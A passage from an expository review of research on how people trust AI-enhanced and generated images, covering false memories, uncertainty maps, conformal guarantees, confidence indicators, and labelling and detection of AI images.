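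In her doctoral work, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that realism did not directly influence trust in the display. She attributed its effects to targets being harder to see in a more detailed scene. Someone who can hardly make out a camouflaged vehicle among realistic bushes has a good reason to rely on the cue, regardless of how much they trust the image.

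These publications probably aren't independent evidence. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), a conference paper, also tested 16 military personnel and examined the same factors as the dissertation, so all three may draw on some of the same sessions. If so, the disagreement is about what the results mean. Sixteen people are also too few to rule out a modest effect of realism on trust.

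Yeh's explanation could also apply to an operator who acts on an enhanced photograph only because no better one exists. Making the photograph look less polished would not change that operator's behaviour much, though providing a second camera angle might.

A more recent experiment also suggests that people can blindly follow a display that has no photographic realism. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 people searched for an object among 48 in a room. Some searched unaided, and others had a headset that showed an arrow towards the object, a small map of its position or a picture of it. For one group, the cue was wrong in 17% of trials.

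The arrow and the map helped more than the picture. But when the cue was wrong, people were more likely to follow the most effective type without checking the scene for themselves. Since an arrow is not realistic, this result suggests that usefulness is enough to discourage checking. Warden and colleagues did not vary realism, so they cannot rule out that it adds to the problem. A sharpening tool that had worked well on its last twenty photographs could likewise discourage a detective from checking its output.

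### Clear pictures and familiar surroundings

A clean picture might also persuade because of what psychologists call processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. Earlier experiments found that people find hard-to-read text and poor audio less credible. Sharpening a photograph makes it easier to take in, so it might make the photograph more credible.

Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, tested this with video, using data they collected in 2023. In their first experiment, 333 Americans watched two minutes of a lesson on viruses. One group saw the original recording, and the other saw it overlaid with a semi-transparent copy of itself that drifted ahead and behind. The overlay left the words unchanged but made the picture unpleasant to watch. On a scale from 1 to 7, the original scored 6.2 for credibility and the distorted version 5.8.

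The distortion lowered credibility somewhat, but viewers still found the lesson highly believable. In a second experiment, with a longer lesson and a fainter distortion, credibility was not significantly lower than for the original. The third experiment replaced the presenter's face, voice or both with synthetic versions. Credibility fell significantly, from 6.18 to 5.64, only when both were synthetic.

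Ease of processing did not explain these results, because the fully synthetic version was about as easy to watch as the original but less credible. Suspicion seems a better explanation. In all three experiments, people who thought someone had digitally altered the video found it less credible. In the first, about 74% of those who saw the distorted version thought it had been altered, against 14% of those who saw the original. This is only a correlation, and doubting the lesson may have made people more likely to suspect the video.

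If suspicion is what lowers belief, a good enhancement is risky because it gives viewers little to suspect. A smooth, sharp face has neither the blur of the original nor the obvious flaws of a crude fake. But Wegmann and colleagues measured belief in a spoken lesson, to which the pictures added almost nothing. When a photograph is used as evidence, viewers draw the claim from the picture itself, so the effect of its clarity could be larger or smaller than four-tenths of a point.

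People can also find a picture credible because it resembles their own surroundings. *Generative Tutorial* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an augmented-reality headset system that uses a view of someone's workspace to generate pictures and short videos of the next step, set among that person's own objects. Twenty-four people arranged flowers, set a table, made a matcha latte and shaped rice cakes, using the system for half of the tasks and ordinary tutorials, filmed in advance somewhere else, for the other half.

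Unlike the material in the lesson on viruses, these pictures were similar to extrapolated images, because the software started from a real view of the table and added something that had not happened yet. The pictures were also often wrong. The researchers tested the kind of commercial models involved and found at least one problem in 67 of 86 images and 82 of 90 videos, such as a duplicated whisk or milk poured into the wrong vessel.

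The pictures were still useful. With generated guidance, participants met 92.8% of the quality criteria, compared with 86.6% with the ordinary tutorials, and took about a second less to decide that a step was finished. Wu and colleagues caution that quicker decisions are not necessarily more accurate. For table setting, where the correct layout depends on convention rather than on the participant's own materials, the average score was lower with generated guidance, although that difference could be due to chance.

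Participants disagreed about whether to trust the pictures. Nine of the 24 trusted generated guidance more than ordinary guidance, nine did not, and six were neutral. One participant said that seeing their own materials in the picture "makes me think this must be how it should be done". Another preferred the filmed tutorials because they showed steps a real person had taken. A third participant considered the generated guidance effective but still worried about hallucinations.

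The resemblance also changed how people dealt with errors. When the generated picture showed something unexpected on a participant's own table, some participants suspected they had made a mistake, which they would have had no reason to do if the picture had shown a stranger's kitchen. One went back over earlier steps after a rubber band appeared in a flower-arranging video. Another described feeling nervous whenever the picture didn't match the table, until they decided the software was at fault.

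Six participants easily dismissed obvious mistakes. For example, a cup with two handles did not confuse anyone about how to make a drink. Plausible images were harder to judge, such as one showing a ball of dough that was larger and more perfect than the real dough seemed able to make. Nothing about the ball looked artificial, so the participant could not tell whether the problem was with the picture or the dough.

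The people in this experiment could compare the picture with the real table in front of them. A detective looking at an enhanced still from last month's robbery cannot make that comparison, nor can a remote operator looking at an outpainted corridor. The experiment therefore suggests how a familiar setting might make an invented detail more believable. For example, a shopkeeper might recognise their own counter in an enhanced image and so accept the face above it. The experiment does not measure how often that would happen.

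### Memory and testimony

A false picture can persuade people more than their own experience of an event. In *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?* (2010), Wade, Green and Nash had each participant play a computerised gambling game next to someone secretly working for the researchers. They later told the participant, falsely, that this partner had cheated. One group watched a digitally altered video that showed the partner cheating, a second was only told that video evidence existed, and a third heard nothing about a video.

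The researchers then asked everyone to sign a statement saying that they had witnessed the cheating, and warned them that the statement could lead to disciplinary action. Those who had watched the video were three times as likely to sign as either of the other groups. Being told that a video existed had no such effect, so seeing it seems to have made the difference.

The University of Warwick, where the team worked, reported that 60 people took part and that almost half of those who watched the fake video were prepared to believe it over what they had seen themselves. If the three groups were about the same size, that was nine or ten people.

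It is also unclear how many of them remembered any cheating. Someone concentrating on their own game may not have watched their partner closely, and a video is normally better evidence than a half-attentive memory, so concluding from the video that the partner had cheated would be a reasonable mistake. Signing a statement that they had witnessed the cheating is harder to justify, because anyone who later relied on the statement would take it for a second source when it was based only on the video.

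An enhanced photograph could contaminate testimony in the same way. If police show a witness a sharpened face and the witness then describes the robber's narrow chin, the witness may be repeating a detail that the software added. In the gambling experiment, however, the researchers made a video to incriminate a particular person and presented it with an accusation. An enhancement program isn't designed to incriminate anyone, and its errors won't necessarily support any particular account.

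Nash and Wade (2009), in *Innocent but proven guilty*, had earlier used the same game to accuse participants themselves of cheating. They told everyone that incriminating video existed and showed half of them a fake. Participants who saw the fake were more likely to confess falsely than those who only heard about it. This is a demanding test of trust in images because people usually know best what they have done, though the fake again came with an accusation.

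Of these experiments, the one in *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to AI enhancement. Its 200 participants looked through 24 photographs for two minutes, played Pac-Man for another two, and then saw a second set labelled "AI-enhanced image". One of four groups saw the original photographs again. Another saw versions in which an AI tool had changed 12 of the 24, for instance by adding a military vehicle, changing a woman's expression or removing signs of melting ice. The third group saw five-second AI videos made from the original photographs, and the fourth saw videos made from the edited ones.

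Everyone then answered questions about the first set, such as whether the bride had been smiling, and said how confident they were in each answer. The researchers counted each wrong answer as a false memory.

| Second set of pictures | Wrong answers on the 12 key details | Confidence in wrong answers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals again | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Videos of the originals | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| AI-edited pictures | 3.8 | 5.0 |
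| Videos of AI-edited pictures | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Seeing the edited pictures added an average of 1.5 wrong answers out of 12, and turning the pictures into videos added about 0.9 more. People were also more confident in their wrong answers after seeing the edited versions, but the paper reports a significant difference from the first group only for the videos.

The group that saw the originals twice still got more than two answers wrong, so not every wrong answer was an implanted memory. Some people had forgotten and guessed. Others may have remembered a detail correctly but mixed up which of the two sets it came from. A witness who made that mistake could do as much harm as one with a vivid false memory, because a court would hear the wrong detail either way.

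The researchers told participants that the second set would contain "filtered" versions of the first and asked for feedback on the filter. Knowing this did not prevent the errors, although the word "enhanced" is a poor description of a picture with an added army vehicle. Every group saw the same label, including the one that got the originals again, so the experiment cannot show whether the label reduced the errors.

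Pataranutaporn and colleagues give the example of a camera app that removes bystanders from a photograph that later matters in a criminal case, but they did not test that situation. Their participants saw pictures of strangers and answered questions a few minutes later, whereas a real witness would have lived through the event and might see the altered picture months afterwards. The researchers also chose edits that changed the meaning of each picture. Generative enhancement may change nothing that anyone will ask about, in which case it would damage memory less.

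Older research on doctored photographs suggests that the surrounding conversation matters too. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment in which half of the participants developed complete or partial false memories of a childhood event after seeing a fake photograph and going through three interviews with guided imagery, in which the interviewer encouraged them to picture the event. Glancing once at an enhanced photograph is a much weaker treatment, but a detective who brings the photograph to several interviews comes closer to the experiment's conditions.

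### Weather forecasters and generated radar

Experts may be harder to sway with realistic images. *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses twenty minutes of rain radar to generate the next ninety minutes. The generated images are forecasts, but they are sharp and have the small-scale structure of real radar.

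The team, from DeepMind and the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, asked 56 professional forecasters to rank the generative model's output against that of two other systems. One was PySTEPS, an established program that moves existing rain along with the estimated wind. The other was Axial Attention, a neural network that represented uncertainty as blur. The researchers hid the systems' names and shuffled their order. Each forecaster ranked the systems' output in 20 cases of medium or heavy rain, and the generative model came first in 88% of the medium cases and 89% of the heavy ones.

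Taken alone, the forecasters' preference for the generative model could be another case of naive realism, because they may have been choosing the picture that looked most like radar. The blurry network did about as well on a standard score for placing rain in the right location, but forecasters described it as "too bland" and "unrealistic".

The forecasters' comments suggest that they were judging more than how realistic the images looked. They praised the generative model for capturing the size and intensity of storm cells. When they preferred another system, they said the generative model let heavy rain fade too early and predicted isolated showers poorly. Other measurements support part of their judgement. The generative model was better than the blurry network at predicting the heaviest rain within an area, which flood warnings depend on. Here the realistic texture was useful, because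 the size of a storm cell affects how much rain falls on one town.

McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues review AI in environmental science in *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (2021). They report the team's own conclusion that the forecasters relied on their expertise and were not swayed by realistic-looking images. But they doubt that this settles the question, and warn that forecasters might sometimes trust such images more than the images deserve.

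The study's design gives reason for that doubt. The forecasters saw the three predictions alongside radar images of what actually happened, so their rankings show that experts can recognise a good generated image when they can compare it with the real one. On a working shift, they would have to decide whether to issue a warning before the rain arrived, with no real image for comparison. The model's alternative forecasts for the same situation also varied less than they should have, so a forecaster who generated several to see how closely they agreed could become too confident.

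In the 2011 terrain experiments, feedback corrected people's misplaced trust in realistic displays. Weather forecasters get such feedback on every shift, because they find out within ninety minutes whether a storm came. Detectives who use an enhanced face to choose a suspect may wait months to learn whether the face was accurate, and they may never find out if the case doesn't reach a clear result.

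## Confidence indicators and what they do to reliance

A detective may never learn whether an enhanced face was accurate, and so needs another way to judge how far to rely on it. One option is a confidence indicator, a number, map, mask or warning that gives an estimate of how reliable the software's output is. It will help only if the estimate matches how often the software is right and people use it sensibly. Researchers often check that match on enhanced images, but the most informative experiments on how people use confidence indicators involved other tasks.

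### Error maps and uncertainty maps

To see exactly where an enhancement went wrong, researchers shrink a sharp photograph, have the software enlarge the copy, and subtract the result from the original. This gives them an error map. Operators use enhancement because they have no sharp original, so they cannot make an error map. They need an uncertainty map, which estimates the likely errors from the recording and the model alone.

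*Super-Resolution of Solar Magnetograms via Adaptive Stratified Ensemble Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Kandalan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sharpens maps of the Sun's magnetic field. The system also produces maps based on reconstruction error and maps of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what a model has learned. One spacecraft instrument recorded magnetic field images from 1996 to 2011, and a successor with four times the resolution has operated since 2010. The researchers could measure the system's errors on 1,569 pairs of images from the period when both were running. An image from 2001 has no sharper original to compare against, so its reconstruction error can't be mapped.

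Kandalan and colleagues also tried to reduce invented detail by leaving out adversarial training, in which one network learns to produce detail that a second network cannot distinguish from real detail. They regard any value in a physical measurement that the original observation cannot support as fabricated data.

### Measuring disagreement between attempts

The simplest uncertainty map comes from running a generator many times on the same recording and measuring how much each pixel varies. The doubtful number-plate character from earlier is an 8 with probability 0.6 and otherwise a 3. A program that samples one of them at random with those probabilities draws the left-hand strokes that distinguish an 8 in 60% of its pictures. If ink has the value 1 and background 0, the standard deviation of those pixels is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. If the odds were 99% to 1%, it would be about 0.10.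 The strokes that both characters share would not vary.

This does not work for a program that always returns the same picture for the same input. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Super-Resolution using ESRGAN*, Adapa, Zullich and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) tried two ways of making such a program's output vary. They trained versions of ESRGAN, a widely used super-resolution network, to enlarge pictures from 64 by 64 pixels to 256 by 256.

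One method, dropout, switches off a random selection of the network's internal signals on each run. Adapa and colleagues gave each signal a 10% chance of being switched off and ran the network ten times. The other method, an ensemble, uses several copies of the network, in their case five, trained on the same pictures from different random starting points. Both methods average the outputs to produce the finished picture and use the standard deviation at each pixel as the uncertainty map.

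The ensemble gave the better results. In the examples shown, pixels that varied more across its five outputs had larger errors on average. The maps highlighted warped text, the edges of objects, and hair and beards, where the small picture had too few pixels to determine the detail. Averaging the five outputs also raised accuracy slightly, from 32.02 to 32.68 dB PSNR on one small test set and from 27.11 to 27.23 on another, although some areas looked a little blurrier.

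An ensemble can still miss uncertainty that comes from the recording itself, which is the kind that matters most when the recording is poor. The copies disagree when their training has left something unsettled, but they may all give the same answer when the recording is ambiguous. Suppose all five copies have correctly learned that an 8 is more likely than a 3, and each is built to return the more likely character. All five will return an 8, and the map will show no uncertainty, even though the character is a 3 in 40% of such cases.

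### Training a network to predict its own errors

A network can also learn to produce an uncertainty map directly, alongside the picture. Ma, Georgoulis and colleagues (2021) did this in *FoV-Net* for views beyond the edge of the frame. They cropped a quarter of the width from each side of videos filmed from cars, using two public collections, KITTI and Cityscapes. Their network had to reconstruct the full width from the current narrow frame and five earlier ones.

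The reconstructed sides mix recorded and generated detail. As a car drives forward, a lamp post leaves the narrow view, but earlier frames still show it. The network can estimate how the camera has moved and place the lamp post where it should now be. Ma and colleagues class such areas as low ambiguity if the placement is accurate and medium ambiguity if it is not. Areas that no frame has shown, such as the street around a corner, have high ambiguity.

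For each pixel outside the narrow frame, part of the training minimises

error / U + U

where *U* is the uncertainty that the network reports, between 0 and 1. Reporting a high *U* shrinks the first term, so the network pays less for a mistake it has flagged. But the second term charges for every bit of uncertainty, so flagging everything is expensive. If the average error on pixels of a certain kind is 0.04, the total is smallest when *U* is 0.2, the square root of the error, which gives 0.04/0.2 + 0.2, or 0.4. Reporting 0.1 gives 0.5 and reporting 0.5 gives 0.58. The training therefore penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution.

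To test the maps, Ma and colleagues removed pixels from each picture 5% at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and measured the average squared error of the remaining pixels after each step. If a map is good, the error falls quickly. They summarised each error curve in one number, where lower is better, and compared the network's map with a random ordering, a map that marked edges as uncertain, and a perfect ordering based on the true errors.

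| Order of removal | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0197 | 0.0080 |
| Edges first | 0.0149 | 0.0070 |
| Network's uncertainty map | 0.0105 | 0.0042 |
| True errors (perfect) | 0.0049 | 0.0021 |

The network's uncertainty map achieved a little over 60% of the possible improvement over a random ordering on both KITTI and Cityscapes. Marking edges alone achieved about a third of the possible improvement on KITTI and a sixth on Cityscapes. An uncertainty map therefore partly shows the unsurprising fact that edges are hard to place, but the network's map added a good deal to that.

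The software had trouble with fast-moving objects. In one failure shown in the paper, a moving white car caused the network to misplace content from earlier images and left a blurred region at the side of the picture. A passing car is one of the most important things that could be outside the frame for someone driving a vehicle remotely.

### Turning a map into a guarantee

A spread of 0.2 means more doubt than a spread of 0.1, but an operator can't tell from either figure how often the picture is wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that provides this error rate by testing the software on pictures with known answers and using the results to set a margin of error.

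Suppose a police laboratory wants to claim that, in 90% of pictures, every pixel lies within the margin shown on the uncertainty map. It collects 99 sharp photographs that the developers did not use for training, degrades them as its cameras would, enhances them and computes an uncertainty map for each. For each photograph, it divides the error at every pixel by the spread at that pixel and keeps the largest ratio as the score. A score of 2 means that no pixel was wrong by more than twice its spread.

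The laboratory sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as its threshold. If the threshold is 3, the laboratory multiplies every new uncertainty map by 3, so a pixel with a spread of 4 brightness levels gets a margin of 12 levels in each direction.

The threshold is the 90th score because the new picture brings the total to a hundred. If all hundred come from the same source and nothing distinguishes the new one, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 10% chance of being among the ten highest and exceeding the threshold. In general, for *n* test pictures and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The rule still holds when the uncertainty map is poor, but the threshold is then high and the margins are too wide to be useful.

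The 90% is an average over similar pictures, and the rate for the kind of picture an operator is examining may be very different. Suppose 80% of the laboratory's pictures come from daylight and 20% from night, and the margin fails for 2.5% of the daylight pictures and 40% of the night ones. The overall failure rate is 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 10%, so the guarantee holds, even though the margin has a 40% chance of failing for a night picture. The laboratory could set a separate threshold for night pictures, but only for categories it had thought of and had enough examples of. The guarantee does not apply to a new picture from a kind of camera that the 99 photographs did not represent.

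A brightness margin at every pixel is also awkward to read, since an operator wants to know whether to believe a number plate. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models* (Adame, Csillag and Goedert, 2025) instead describes a method that produces a mask dividing the picture into a trusted area, where every pixel's spread is below a threshold, and a distrusted one. The method works with commercial generators whose inner workings are secret, because it only needs to run the generator several times and compare the outputs.

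Their usual guarantee, unlike the laboratory's 90%, is that the worst error inside each picture's trusted area will not exceed a chosen level, α, on average. They score errors from 0 to 3. With 99 test pictures, the method adds up the worst error from each, adds 3 in case the new picture is as bad as possible, and divides by 100. For an α of 0.1, the 99 worst errors can total no more than 7. An average of 0.1 could mean a faint error in every picture, or a serious error in one picture out of ten and none in the rest.

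The guarantee is easier to interpret when people compare each test picture with its original and mark the differences they notice. A picture's error is then 1 if any marked difference falls inside the trusted area and 0 otherwise, so the average error is the share of pictures with such a difference. Adame and colleagues show examples with a level of 0.187, meaning that at most about 19% of similar pictures should have a noticeable mistake in the trusted area. Even at that fairly lenient level, the masks in their examples marked large parts of the picture as untrusted.

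Blurring both pictures before comparing them, in some cases with a blur 64 pixels wide, produced larger trusted areas. The blur reduces the weight of a few wrong pixels among many correct ones. This makes sense for grass or gravel but is risky for evidence, because a wrong character on a distant sign may consist of only a few pixels. The mask could then mark the sign as trusted without violating its guarantee.

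The method assumes that the generator has not already seen the test pictures, which is hard to ensure for models trained on much of the internet. Adame and colleagues calculate that if 20 of the 99 pictures had been in the training data, the bound would rise by a factor of 100/80, from 0.1 to 0.125. In their experiments with a collection of high-resolution photographs, the measured error stayed just below the chosen level.

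### When every attempt agrees on the wrong answer

A generator's repeated attempts reflect the odds it has learned, which may differ from the odds in the world. Suppose a model rarely saw a certain style of 3 in training, so it generates an 8 for the doubtful character with probability 0.99, when the character in such recordings is actually an 8 only 60% of the time. Ten attempts will all return an 8 about 90% of the time. The map will then be blank, showing the operator no disagreement, but the character will be a 3 in four cases out of ten. If the model had learned the correct odds, ten identical 8s would occur in only 0.6% of cases.

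Checking whether several programs agree is not a reliable safeguard either. *Leveraging Vision-Language Models to Select Trustworthy Super-Resolution Samples Generated by Diffusion Models* (Korkmaz, Tekalp and Doğan, 2025) includes a crop from an urban photograph in which leading super-resolution programs restored the 5 in the number 45 as a 6. Programs trained on similar pictures can acquire similar priors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses.

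Conformal calibration can reveal that a generator is sometimes confidently wrong, if the test pictures include such mistakes, but it cannot show where they are. To exclude a wrong pixel that has almost no spread, a mask based on spread must also exclude every pixel with the same spread or more, which leaves a very small trusted area or none. An operator would at least know not to rely on the tool, but would lose the detail it had restored correctly.

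### Pilots, income forecasts and city photographs

Some of the best evidence that confidence indicators can help comes from aviation. Ice can make an aircraft stall, and the right response depends on where the ice has formed. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, and the other half saw continual updates on its confidence.

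Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This suggests that the display was useful because pilots who doubted the system could try something else and see within moments how the aircraft reacted. A detective has no similarly quick way to test a doubt about an enhanced face.

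In a related icing study by Sarter and colleagues, accurate advice improved pilots' handling of the aircraft, but inaccurate advice made it worse than it was with no aid. The harm was greatest when the display showed commands rather than the state of the aircraft, and when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. For an enhanced picture, the equivalent of a command might be a finished number plate ready to type into a database. A description of the recording, such as "the last character is an 8 or a 3", would leave more of the judgement to the operator.

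A better sense of when to trust a system does not always lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age and occupation, and judged 40 cases after 20 practice ones. They made their own prediction first, then chose between it and the AI's. Half also saw a confidence score, stated as how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar individuals. The researchers checked beforehand that these scores matched the actual results.

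People who saw the AI's confidence scores relied on it more when its confidence was above 80%, while people who did not see them relied on it about equally at all confidence levels. This held even for participants who had to accept or reject the AI's prediction without seeing it. But the scores did not make people's final answers significantly more accurate. Working alone, people were right 65% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time.

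Zhang and colleagues explain that the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. When the AI had high confidence, people usually agreed with it already, so the score could change few of their decisions. When it had low confidence, people's own judgement was no better than the AI's. Giving some participants an important fact that the AI lacked, the marital status of the person in each case, did not significantly change the effect of the scores.

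This explanation applies well to blurred photographs. If a map marks the last character on a plate as doubtful, a detective may be no better at reading it. The warning is more useful to someone who has another source of information, such as a witness's description or the serial number that police used to identify the bass in Auckland. It is also more useful if the operator can decide not to act. Participants in the census experiment always had to give an answer, so they could not benefit from recognising that neither prediction was good enough.

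Zhang and colleagues also tested a chart showing how much each fact contributed to the AI's prediction. The chart had no detectable effect on when people relied on the AI, but only nine people saw it, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

### What an overconfident score does

Confidence scores are often wrong, and people have few ways of finding out. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people in three groups of 42 decide whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's choice with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Participants did ten practice cases and then 30 more without learning whether they were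 right.

Only 26% of people who worked with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed that it was underconfident. Most people in both groups thought the AI's confidence was about right. People who saw overconfident scores had a misuse rate of 41%, compared with 28% for people who saw well-calibrated scores. This rate reflects how much wrong advice they accepted. Underconfident scores mainly raised the disuse rate, which reflects how much correct advice people rejected.

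In a second experiment, another 126 people read a statement before practising that the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, with an example of what that meant. After each practice case they learned whether their answer was right, and at the end of the practice they saw how accurate they and the AI had been.

| AI's average confidence | Help given | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy with the AI |
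|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (accurate) | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |

With both the statement and the feedback, 74% of people recognised that the AI was overconfident, and the misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%. But the disuse rate rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. People lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence percentages, although the answers were as accurate as before. They had learned that the AI exaggerated its confidence, but not which of its answers were wrong. Because people received the statement and the feedback together, the experiment cannot show what a warning alone would do.

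People in every group still did better with the AI than without it, so overconfident scores made the advice less helpful but not harmful. The outcome could be different where a mistake does much more harm than a correct action does good, because an inflated score could lead an operator to act when an accurate one would not.

Neither experiment involved image restoration. The census task had no pictures, and in the city task the AI classified ordinary photographs without altering them. Participants saw a single confidence percentage for each answer, whereas different parts of a restored image can deserve different levels of trust. People would probably also fail to notice overconfidence in an enhanced photograph, because they would have even less to check it against. But the 26% and 41% rates come from the city task and are not estimates for detectives or radiologists.

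### Scores, maps, masks and alternatives

Suppose the software assigns 99% confidence to each of the first six characters on a seven-character license plate, but lower confidence to the last. Developers could show that uncertainty in several ways.

| Display | What the operator would see | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | A percentage for the whole plate | Effects on reliance, but in tasks without restored images |
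| Heat map | A bright patch on the last character | How well the map matches pixel errors |
| Mask | The last character covered | Errors left in the trusted area |
| Several completions | One plate ending in 8 and another ending in 3 | How people read a number from many versions |
| Original alongside | The blur next to a sharp 8 | Changes of mind after advice on an unaltered photograph |

A single confidence score has the best evidence from experiments with people but is the least suitable for a picture. If a system reads six characters of a number plate with 99% confidence and the seventh with 60%, its average confidence is 93%, which sounds reassuring. But the chance that the whole plate is right, if errors are independent, is 0.99⁶ × 0.6, or about 56%. The operator can't tell from either figure that almost all the doubt is about one character. An operator who knew that could search for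 both versions of the plate.

A heat map shows which parts of an image are uncertain, and developers often present this as its value to users. Adapa and colleagues infer from the match between spread and error that their maps can give useful feedback to a person working with enlarged pictures. Ma and colleagues suggest that their maps may benefit decisions in robotics and driving, but they tested the maps only against pixels. These results don't show whether people can use such a map region by region. They would have to notice the bright patch, connect it to the detail they care about and doubt, for example, a sharp 8 that looks as real as the rest of a number plate. If the map also lights up along every harmless edge, they could learn to ignore it.

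Adame and colleagues call their mask intuitive but did not test it on users either. If the software covers the doubtful area completely, nobody can mistake an invented character there for a real one, but the operator loses whatever the software got right. One fixed threshold also cannot suit both a routine inquiry and an arrest. A mask may also lead people to assume that the uncovered area is correct, even though the mask's guarantee allows for some errors there.

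Several completions show the alternatives, which a heat map cannot do. Korkmaz and colleagues had a program generate 100 enlarged versions of the number 45 and asked 65 people what the number was. Thirty-three (51%) answered correctly, 16 said 43 and seven said 46. That is an improvement only if fewer people would have read a single version correctly. As a rough comparison, the language model GPT-4o read 44 of the 100 versions as 45 when given them one at a time.

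The researchers wanted one trustworthy picture, so they selected a few of the best versions and averaged them. That removes the information most useful to an operator, which is that a quarter of the people saw a 43. Their selection method would also be hard to use in an investigation. In a test with a handwritten 5, they narrowed down 324 versions using a model's confidence that the digit was a 5. With an unknown plate, investigators wouldn't know which answer to check for, and checking for a suspect's plate would favour versions that matched it.

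The number of versions matters too. If the generator has a 60% chance of producing an 8, four versions will all show an 8 about 13% of the time. A possibility with a 5% chance will be missing from ten versions about 60% of the time. Operators would therefore need to know how many versions the software had made, and they could not rule out a possibility just because it did not appear.

Of these displays, only the untouched original does not depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability. It lets the operator see that the sharp character was a smudge, and it makes the shrinking check possible. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, however, people looked at an unaltered photograph and committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, and the overconfident scores still led them to accept more wrong advice. An original next to an enhanced copy may have even less influence if the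 operator sees the enhanced copy first. Showing the original first and asking for a written reading of the plate would at least record what the operator could see without help.

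## Labels, provenance records and the limits of judging by eye

An operator can compare an enhanced picture with its original only if someone has kept the original and a record linking the two. Most people who see the picture later have only the enhanced copy. They can judge it by eye, rely on a label such as "AI-generated", or look for a provenance record, which describes where an image came from and how people and programs have changed it.

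### Origin, changes and truth

Suppose a security camera photographs a blue car outside a shop, and someone uses an AI tool to redraw its unreadable number plate. The picture then appears online with the caption "The car used in Friday's robbery". A viewer might want to know where the picture came from, what has changed in it, and whether the caption is true. Knowing that a camera took the photograph and an AI tool generated the plate answers the first two questions but not the third. The robbers may have used that car even if the plate is wrong, and an unedited photograph from the previous week could mislead viewers if it had the same caption.

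A label that allows only "AI" or "not AI" is inadequate for this picture. "AI-generated" suggests that there was no car, although the camera recorded its colour and shape. "Not AI" encourages people to trust the number plate, which AI redrew. "Edited with AI" is accurate, but it would be equally accurate if the software had only tidied the pavement. Viewers need a label closer to "number plate redrawn by AI", along with access to the original.

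Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026). The researchers discussed labels with 18 people from the United States and the European Union. A few thought minor AI edits, such as filters, needed no label. Others wanted a label on every AI edit, because even a subtle change can alter what a picture means. Some suggested separate labels for edited pictures, though one participant worried that this would overcomplicate the system.

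### How well people recognise generated images

Even the simpler task of recognising a wholly generated image is hard. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people in a quiet room with a high-resolution screen and no time limit. One group saw everyday scenes, and the other saw subjects such as war, disasters, politics and medicine. Each person judged 120 images, half of them AI-generated. Some were original files, some had been sent through social media and messaging services several times, and some were scans or photographs of a print or screen. Participants then looked at a few examples and took the test again.

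On average, they recognised 58% of the AI images of everyday scenes and 40% of those of special scenes. These figures combine both rounds of the test, but the results varied with the condition of the file.

| AI images | Recognised before examples | Recognised after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, original files | 65% | 66% |
| Everyday scenes, reposted | 47% | 66% |
| Everyday scenes, scanned or rephotographed | 42% | 63% |
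| Special scenes, original files | 46% | 59% |
| Special scenes, reposted | 23% | 42% |
| Special scenes, scanned or rephotographed | 29% | 38% |

The first round is closer to coming across a picture without preparation. Its averages were 51% for everyday scenes and 33% for special ones. Everyone saw the examples before the second round, so practice alone may explain part of the improvement.

Participants correctly accepted about 80% of the real images. When asked what they would assume if they could not decide, 89% of the special-scene group said they would assume an image was AI-generated. Li and colleagues interpret this as a crisis of trust, but the group's judgements did not match their stated suspicion. They had called only about 30% of the images AI-generated, when half were.

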